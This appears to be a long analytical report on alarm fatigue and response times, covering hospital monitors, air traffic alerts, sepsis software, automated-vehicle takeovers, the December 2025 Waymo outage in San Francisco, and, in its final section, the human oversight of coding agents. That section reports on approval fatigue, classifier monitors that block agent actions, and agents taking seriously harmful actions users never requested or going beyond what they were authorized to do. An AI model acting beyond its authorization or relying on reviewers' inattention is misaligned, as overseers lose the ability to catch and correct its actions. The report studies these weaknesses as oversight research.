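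Nurses also seem to have judged well. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, they responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general. If so, most of the slow responses were to nonactionable alarms. But 50 is a small number, and an average under a minute could include one dangerously late response. The comparison may also be partly circular. If the second study defined actionable alarms as the first did, an alarm that a nurse answered at once was more likely to lead to an intervention and so to count as actionable, while an alarm would have counted as nonactionable if the child recovered during a ten-minute delay.

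The second study does not rule out a slower kind of learning either. Nurses in their first year responded about twice as fast as the others, perhaps because they had not yet heard years of false alarms, or because they were less able to tell which alarms could wait. Response times also lengthened with each hour of a shift. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* attributed this to chronic alarm fatigue, but long shifts also tire people when there are no alarms.

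### What a short wait can reveal

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, followed ten premature infants in a Dutch intensive care unit with private rooms. When a critical alarm sounded and no nurse was in the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds 26% of the time. This low rate may partly reflect nurses' judgment, since they also received each alarm on a handheld device and reported in a questionnaire that they checked it before deciding whether to go. They went more often for a slow heartbeat than for low blood oxygen, and faster for infants who were unstable.

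Nurses were also more likely to come the longer an alarm lasted. Half of the low-oxygen alarms were over within ten seconds, before most nurses could have reached the room. In a newborn unit in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting half a minute would have eliminated most of these alarms. But Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute to death and disability in very premature infants, and a 30-second wait would use up half of that minute before the nurse set off.

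Staff in Swedish emergency departments seem to have reserved fast responses for the most serious alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three departments over two months. The median time to confirm an alarm at the monitor was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. They estimated that 50 extra alarms an hour would add about 0.4 seconds to the median for high-severity alarms and 10 seconds to the median for low-severity ones.

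These delays are far shorter than those in the American studies, partly because pressing a button to confirm an alarm is a smaller task than going to see a patient. The data also didn't show which alarms were false. In interviews, though, staff said they ignored alarms when busy or when the same patient kept setting them off, and one nurse compared it to the boy who cried wolf.

### Air traffic controllers who did not slow down

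The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a conflict alert warns that two aircraft may come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar data for 495 of these alerts at US centres that handle aircraft between airports. On average, 45% were false, with a range of 28 to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded later. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close.

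Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alert at a glance and did not depend on it to find the conflict. An operator who has to send someone to check a pump after an alarm lacks this advantage. The controllers also had less of it when a conflict was hard to picture, and in those cases they relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less.

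The study's result also may not hold where true alerts are much rarer, since more than half of its alerts were true. On the hospital ward, only 39% of the alarms were accurate and about one in 100 called for action. In one West African airspace, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024).

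The share of alerts counted as false depends on whether controllers' responses are assumed to be correct. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts were nuisances, based partly on whether and when controllers responded. This is a sensible way to measure how useful alerts are, but it cannot show whether controllers wrongly ignored some of them, because an ignored alert looks like a nuisance.

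### Alerts about computer intrusions

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organization's computers for intrusions. Its software raises an alert when it detects suspicious activity, and an analyst decides whether an attack is under way. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

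Practitioners in the study said that many supposed false positives were what it calls benign triggers. The software had correctly detected activity that was legitimate, such as an administrator running a tool that an intruder might also use. These alerts resemble the accurate but nonactionable alarms on the children's ward. To dismiss one, the analyst needs to know what is normal in that organization, and the alert often contains too little information to show whether the activity is legitimate.

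Analysts who learn these explanations can work faster, but the same alert may one day have a different cause. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe the risk on a submarine, where one list might show a hidden intrusion next to a notice about outdated printer firmware. Some alerts never clear because of how the supplier installed the system. Conklin and colleagues argue that an operator who has seen mostly false alerts is rational to treat the display as noise, but that doing so becomes catastrophic when a true alert arrives.

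Their paper proposes a design and has no new data on how analysts respond. It cites Bonafide and colleagues as evidence that false alarms measurably slow the response to true events, a stronger claim than the hospital study supports. It also repeats figures from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection software: security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false. These figures are a reason to measure the problem independently, since Vectra has a commercial interest in high numbers.

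In a controlled experiment by Layman and Roden (2023), participants judged whether simulated intrusion alerts were true or false. In one group 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other 86%. The group with more false alerts took 40% longer at the median and had 47% lower precision, which is the share of alerts judged true that really were true. This group did not miss significantly more of the true alerts.

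The smaller share of true alerts could by itself explain the lower precision. If people in both groups judged 80% of true alerts and 80% of false alerts correctly, their precision would be 80% when half the alerts are true and about half that, 39%, when 14% are. The extra time is harder to explain this way, which suggests that false alerts can delay people who are still trying to judge each one carefully. An experiment that tells participants to classify every alert can't show what happens once analysts stop examining them, as they may after months of false alerts or, in other work, of routine approval prompts.

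### Sepsis alerts and the three-hour confirmation

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save patients, so hospitals use software to search medical records for warning signs. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested one widely used program, the Epic Sepsis Model, at the University of Michigan's hospital. It flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

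Another program had much better results. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning and prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert. Henry and colleagues (2022) reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. When a clinician confirmed a patient's alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other patients with sepsis.

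In a companion study at five hospitals, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality in that group was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the other 2,657, a relative reduction of about 19%.

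Those patients may have survived for reasons other than prompt confirmation. All of them had alerts, and nobody assigned the confirmation times at random. A patient with a fever and an obvious infection is easy to diagnose, so the doctor confirms the alert quickly and might have ordered antibiotics just as soon without it. A patient with confusing symptoms gets a late confirmation and late treatment, and may also have a condition that is harder to treat. Quick confirmation could also reflect a well-staffed ward, where patients do better for other reasons. Some biases work the other way, since doctors may respond fastest to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for severity, but only with what the records contained.

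Alerts can also reflect what doctors already suspect. Kamran and colleagues (2024) retested the Epic model at Michigan, measuring how often it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without. It did so 87% of the time when they included every prediction made during the hospital stay. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. TREWS is a different program, but a quick confirmation of any sepsis alert may come from a doctor who had already reached the diagnosis.

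A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. Arabi and colleagues (2025) introduced sepsis alerts in 45 wards of five Saudi Arabian hospitals, in random order, and compared patients treated before their ward's alerts went live with those treated after, 60,055 in all. Before that date, the software recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone. After adjustment, patients on wards with live alerts were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Staff on those wards were more likely to order fluids and measure lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe sepsis, within three hours of an alert.

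The Saudi trial doesn't test TREWS, because its alerts came from a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, without machine learning. It is better evidence that showing staff an alert can save lives, even when many alerts are false. But the researchers randomized when each ward's alerts went live and let staff decide how quickly to respond, so the trial provides no basis for choosing a response window of three hours rather than one or six.

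## Takeover requests and remote assistance for automated vehicles

Staff in the Saudi sepsis trial decided for themselves how soon to respond to an alert, but the driver of an automated car may have only seconds to take back control. A remote assistant may have no time limit while driverless cars wait for an answer.

### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. When the system can no longer continue, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). When the car can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. When the reason is unforeseen, the car must issue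 the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The car has to make its takeover request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began, though it may begin at once if there is a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

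The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the current version raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres. At 130 km/h, a car whose driver never responds travels more than half a kilometre before it stops:

| Seconds after the request | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance travelled |
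|---|---|---|
| 0 | The request begins | 0 metres |
| 4 | The warning has become more insistent | 144 metres |
| 10 | The car may start to brake | 361 metres |
| 19 | The car has stopped | 524 metres |

At 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 200 metres.

If a collision is imminent during those ten seconds, the car must brake or steer by itself, even while the request is open, so the driver does not have to prevent the crash. If the driver responds late, the car will usually be slowing down or stopped. This is much better than driving on regardless, but a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard.

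UNECE also requires the car to suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in displays as soon as the takeover request begins. This removes one competing demand on her attention, but it doesn't stop her from using a handheld phone.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request included a sound or vibration.

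Takeover times depended strongly on how much time the experimenters allowed. Many experiments put an obstacle a few seconds ahead, so the drivers had to hurry. Their average of 2.7 seconds therefore doesn't show how soon a driver would respond to a non-urgent request on an empty road, or that the regulation's ten-second limit is generous.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when they could do so in their own time. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about four and a half seconds for drivers watching the road and about six for drivers reading a magazine. If takeover times followed the lognormal curve used earlier for control-room crews, with a spread of 0.5, about 6% of the first group and 15% of the second would take longer than ten seconds. Real drivers would probably take over faster, since the experiment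 had no escalating warning to hurry them.

Other warnings in the car can compete with a takeover request. A failed sensor, for example, might end the automation and bring up a message on the dashboard. The braking experiments showed that when two simple signals come close together, the response to the second is delayed by only a few tenths of a second. But a driver who stops to read the message before looking at the road could lose several seconds.

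### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

Most takeover times are measured up to the moment drivers touch the wheel or a pedal, which they can do before they know what is around them. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) had drivers write an email, read the news or watch a video before a takeover request. These tasks hardly changed how soon the drivers put their hands on the wheel, but the distracted drivers then stayed in their lane less well. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared drivers given five seconds of warning with drivers given seven. Those with less warning reacted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more.

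Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver doesn't need such a complete picture just to stay in her lane, but to change lanes at once she needs to know how fast the car behind is approaching. If she took the wheel after three seconds, she may not know that.

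The UN regulation partly accounts for this. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that she is attentive before it switches off. It can infer this from the direction of her eyes or head. This check prevents a handover to a driver who is still looking at her phone, but camera images of her looking at the road don't show what she has understood.

### What a remote assistant does

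A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. When a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a pool of remote assistants. The next available assistant with the right training answers and returns to the pool. Waymo described this arrangement in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The assistants do not watch the cars continuously or steer them, and the car may reject their advice. They answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve most questions themselves before an answer arrives.

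Other companies give their remote staff more control. Tesla told the senator's office that its operators can move a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. If remote advice doesn't get a Waymo car moving, someone usually has to go to it in person.

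The average time operators take to answer requests for remote assistance is reassuring only when the requests arrive separately. In December 2025, a power cut created the same need for assistance in hundreds of cars.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. A backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

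In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals first went dark at about noon and that there were no notable problems for several hours. However, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for other fire crews.

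At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. At 5:14, an ambulance set out for a call near Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

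Meanwhile, at 5:32, firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car completely blocked the avenue for another crew. The city had sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 telling companies to keep their cars out of the area. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55. Cars already on the streets still had to park or return to their depots, and SFMTA received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

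Riders also had trouble getting help. One told Fortune (2025) that he tried customer support for about three minutes from a stationary car, then gave up and got out.

### What the numbers leave out

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing shows that that figure refers to stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

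The count of 1,593 stops probably overstates the effect of the dark signals, since Waymo pointed out that ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of them. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it probably missed some because its staff put running the transit system ahead of writing reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four.

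Neither set of figures includes how long the cars blocked traffic, and Waymo's total counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed the streets, according to SFCTA.

City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. But 31 calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes, which a small team with no other work could have answered promptly. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline. Its event response team, which deals with police and collisions, belongs to the same remote workforce, so emergency calls and requests from cars may have drawn on the same staff.

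### Why waiting became harmful

Waiting is a sensible default for a single car at a dark junction, because stopping for a few seconds does little harm and avoids the greater danger of driving into crossing traffic. However, even one stopped car can cause problems. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* mentions a video from Austin, Texas, of a Waymo car blocking a street that emergency crews were trying to enter during a mass shooting.

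When hundreds of cars request help at once, each waits longer and blocks the road while it waits. The traffic behind it can trap more robotaxis and slow the crews sent to collect them. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that some of the cars were blocking one another. An assistant may then have to free the car at the front before advice to the others is useful. A queue that treats each car as a separate case doesn't identify which car must move first, even if assistants answer every request in turn.

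Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He called this an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies, because hiring more assistants would not fix a queue handled in the wrong order.

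The staffing figures Waymo has since published cannot settle the matter. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If all 829 cars had asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 assistants could have answered them all in about six minutes. If only ten were free to help San Francisco and each answer took a minute, the last car would have waited about 83 minutes. Waymo has not disclosed how many requests arrived or how many assistants were free to answer them.

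The cars also had no limit on how long they would wait for an assistant. Waymo explained that they were designed to wait at the dark signals until an assistant answered. Waymo wrote to Senator Markey that a car that loses its connection to the assistants can drive on until it finds a place to pull over. If no assistant answered, a car with a working connection could therefore stand at a junction indefinitely, while one without a connection might have pulled over.

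Smith thinks this affects how a car should be classified. On the scale of driving automation, a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over, while a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe condition on its own. Smith says a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. If he is right, the remote assistant has taken on part of the human driver's job without the ten-second request and automatic stop that the UN regulation provides for drivers.

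### Waymo's changes

Waymo said after the power cut that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. It has since changed its software so that staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region get more information about the outage and should send fewer requests. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden increase in requests about dark signals.

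Fewer requests would shorten the queue without extra staff, so this is a stronger remedy than asking assistants to hurry. However, Waymo's filing gives no figure for the reduction, and the change applies only to power cuts. Koopman was concerned about an earthquake, which could damage roads and disrupt communications as well as knock out traffic signals. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that he wanted regulators to make companies prove they could handle one. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of drone operators described earlier, called for federal regulation of remote operations and for backup staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Both wanted additional permit requirements for companies whose fleets exceed a certain size.

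Koopman also thought that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco reports that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic. The timing of the city's reports supports Koopman, because if most of the trouble comes after the suspension, a company that waits for a backlog before suspending service acts too late.

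Waymo told the supervisors that it had also given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a way to prioritize problems. It declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster or to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Its published totals imply about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty, but that average is a poor guide to the staff a city would need in an emergency, as the fan-out examples showed.

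*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes an inquiry into seven companies. All of them also refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, the other number needed to estimate the workload. The report criticizes Waymo for employing half its assistants in the Philippines, partly because signals take longer to get there. According to Waymo, the median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for its American centres. That difference could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it was negligible compared with the minutes that cars waited for an answer in San Francisco.

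A prompt answer can also be wrong. The same report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo maintains that its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one did not. An assistant who connects to a car for a few seconds, like a driver who has just taken the wheel, has little time to understand the road, and the assistant sees it only through the car's cameras.

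### Time limits for remote staff

California has since set time limits for answering emergency services. A 2024 law, AB 1777, required companies to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes these rules. Since 1 July 2026, remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer calls to the emergency line within 30 seconds. Emergency crews near a car must also be able to reach remote staff through its voice link within 30 seconds.

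Officials can now also order automated vehicles out of an emergency area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes" of receiving the message. The wording could mean that a company has two minutes to instruct its cars or that the cars have two minutes to leave. Under the second reading, a company could instruct its cars promptly and still miss the deadline because traffic has boxed one in.

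Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the San Francisco hearing, contrasted the 30-second requirement with the 50-minute hold. The rule should prevent such a hold if companies staff the line for a surge, but it does not ensure that the car is moved quickly. When the ambulance got stuck, city staff first called 14 minutes after it had set out and called again 27 minutes later because they were still waiting for a field team. A 30-second answer might have brought the team sooner, but it would not have shortened the team's trip through the jammed streets.

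Remote assistants must now be able to immobilize a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. But neither the department's announcement nor the committee's paper mentions a limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant's answer, even though that delay started the trouble at the dark traffic signals. Senator Markey's office also found no federal standards for remote assistance.

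California will collect better data on some of the consequences. Companies must report when a car becomes immobilized in an active traffic lane, for how many minutes, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were immobilized at once. However, a car counts as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the scene or remotely. Under that definition, the reports would omit more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops, however long the cars had waited for an answer.

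## Supervising software agents: approvals, alerts and reporting deadlines

Software agents can also stop and wait for a person, as Waymo's cars did at the dark signals. A coding agent, which writes and tests software by itself, may pause partway through a task to request permission to run a command or change a file. The developer who started it has to answer. Other staff review alerts about what agents have done, and a company whose agents cause serious harm may have to report it to the authorities. The three tasks have different response windows:

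| Task | What starts the clock | How long it runs | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an approval prompt | The agent's request | Often no fixed limit | The agent waits |
| Reviewing an alert about an agent | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity | The company decides | The agent may carry on |
| Reporting an incident | The incident or its discovery, depending on the law | For some AI models in the EU, "without undue delay" | The authorities may not find out |

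In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce an AI system's risks. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. By that measure, a developer who approves a command that deletes a customer database has failed, even if she responded within two seconds.

### Approvals and vetoes

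An approval prompt can safely go unanswered as long as waiting does no harm. By contrast, Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation includes a level at which the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. The most automated drone software in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment worked this way, giving operators 30 seconds to veto.

Approval rules and veto windows fail differently when requests overlap. Suppose ten agents each propose an action at the same moment, and a supervisor needs ten seconds to judge each one. If every action needs her approval, she judges all ten, but the last one waits 100 seconds. If actions proceed unless she vetoes them within 30 seconds, she has time to judge three, and the other seven go ahead unexamined.

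Many developers rely on an informal version of the veto. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 57% of developers said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. Nobody sets a response window for this. If the agent doesn't need permission, the developer has only until it acts, which may be a second or two.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also run in "auto mode", in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user has to decide. If the agent has no interface for asking a user, the software ends the process. Under a limited-time veto, an agent that couldn't reach anyone would continue instead.

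### How closely people read approval prompts

The same page reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively. But if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though a developer may disagree with a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a routine command.

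Anthropic also had a vendor test users' attention directly. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

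The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Differences between testers may also explain part of the drop during the session, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But even developers three times as careful would approve more than half of such commands.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, less than one percentage point more.

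These results need independent confirmation because Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published them. Its earlier page reports a weaker result on real cases, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic also warns there that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

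The survey by Wu and colleagues provides independent evidence, although it relies on self-reports. Among 203 users of coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review doesn't replace careful approval, because an agent can read a secret file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

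Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because people who use agents more may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with closer review or more safeguards.

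Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review. A diff gives the reader something specific to check, but many prompts don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. Of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval in 80 and the prompt was uninformative in 31, so at least six involved both. A prompt may name a script, for example, without showing what it does. A longer response window would help with a prompt like that only if the developer used the time to open the script.

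The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) stopped reviewing the information they were asked to approve because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. This loss of attention after repeated requests is known as *approval fatigue*. According to the study, repeated approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

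Some users eventually remove the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to The Decoder, which describes an Anthropic usage study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. The agent then proceeds by default instead of waiting for approval, and the user usually gets no fixed period in which to object.

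### Review times and the number of agents per person

People who review finished work have more time than those who answer prompts, but they may not spend it reviewing. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied pull requests, which are proposals to add code to a shared project. They took 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025 and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second:

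| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from pull request to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, dropping from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues consider this most consistent with habituation under a growing workload. They interpret the results to mean that pull requests waited longer in a queue and reviewers then spent less time inspecting them.

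Better code could produce much the same pattern, since reviewers would approve it more often and have less to comment on. Developers updated the agents during the period, and the study did not directly measure code quality. It also did not measure how long reviewers spent reading. Agents waited longer for an answer, but the 13.5 hours include nights, meetings and other work, so the wait does not indicate how careful the review was.

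Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. They may have become habituated to agents' code, or agents' code may have improved.

In some oversight tasks, people have too little time. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They reported doing better when they looked for the system's typical errors or concentrated on borderline cases.

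More time would not necessarily have improved the checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that caused no visible error. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. They resembled the nuclear crews misled by a false valve reading.

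The number of agents one person can supervise is much less certain than the number of prompts people approve. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks on them when needed, but one satisfied user in a vendor's article is not enough evidence to set a staffing limit. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 74% of developers used at least three agents, but this figure counts the products they used, not the number running at the same time. The survey's figures on mental effort are more useful, since 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

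Supervisors' workload also depends on how often the agents need help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review takes equally long, the same staff could handle about a third more work from the second system.

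Removing approval prompts lets each agent run longer before it needs a person, so one person can supervise more agents (a higher fan-out). But it may only postpone the work. Anthropic says business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. If people still review each one, they will spend some of the time saved on prompts reviewing the extra pull requests. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) avoided much of this burden by delegating fairly small tasks, which made later review easier and live monitoring optional. Longer tasks would test whether one person can still follow several agents.

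### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Overload and fatigue are temporary, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does lasting damage to the skills it requires. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue that someone supervising an agent has to pursue her own goal while also authorizing the agent's actions, checking their accuracy, judging whether they are safe and anticipating their consequences. The agent produces plans, tool results and explanations faster than she can read them, so she comes to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the underlying work, she knows less about it and becomes less able to recognize errors. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called the same problem in industrial control an irony of automation.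 The operator gets less practice as the machine improves, but still has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle.

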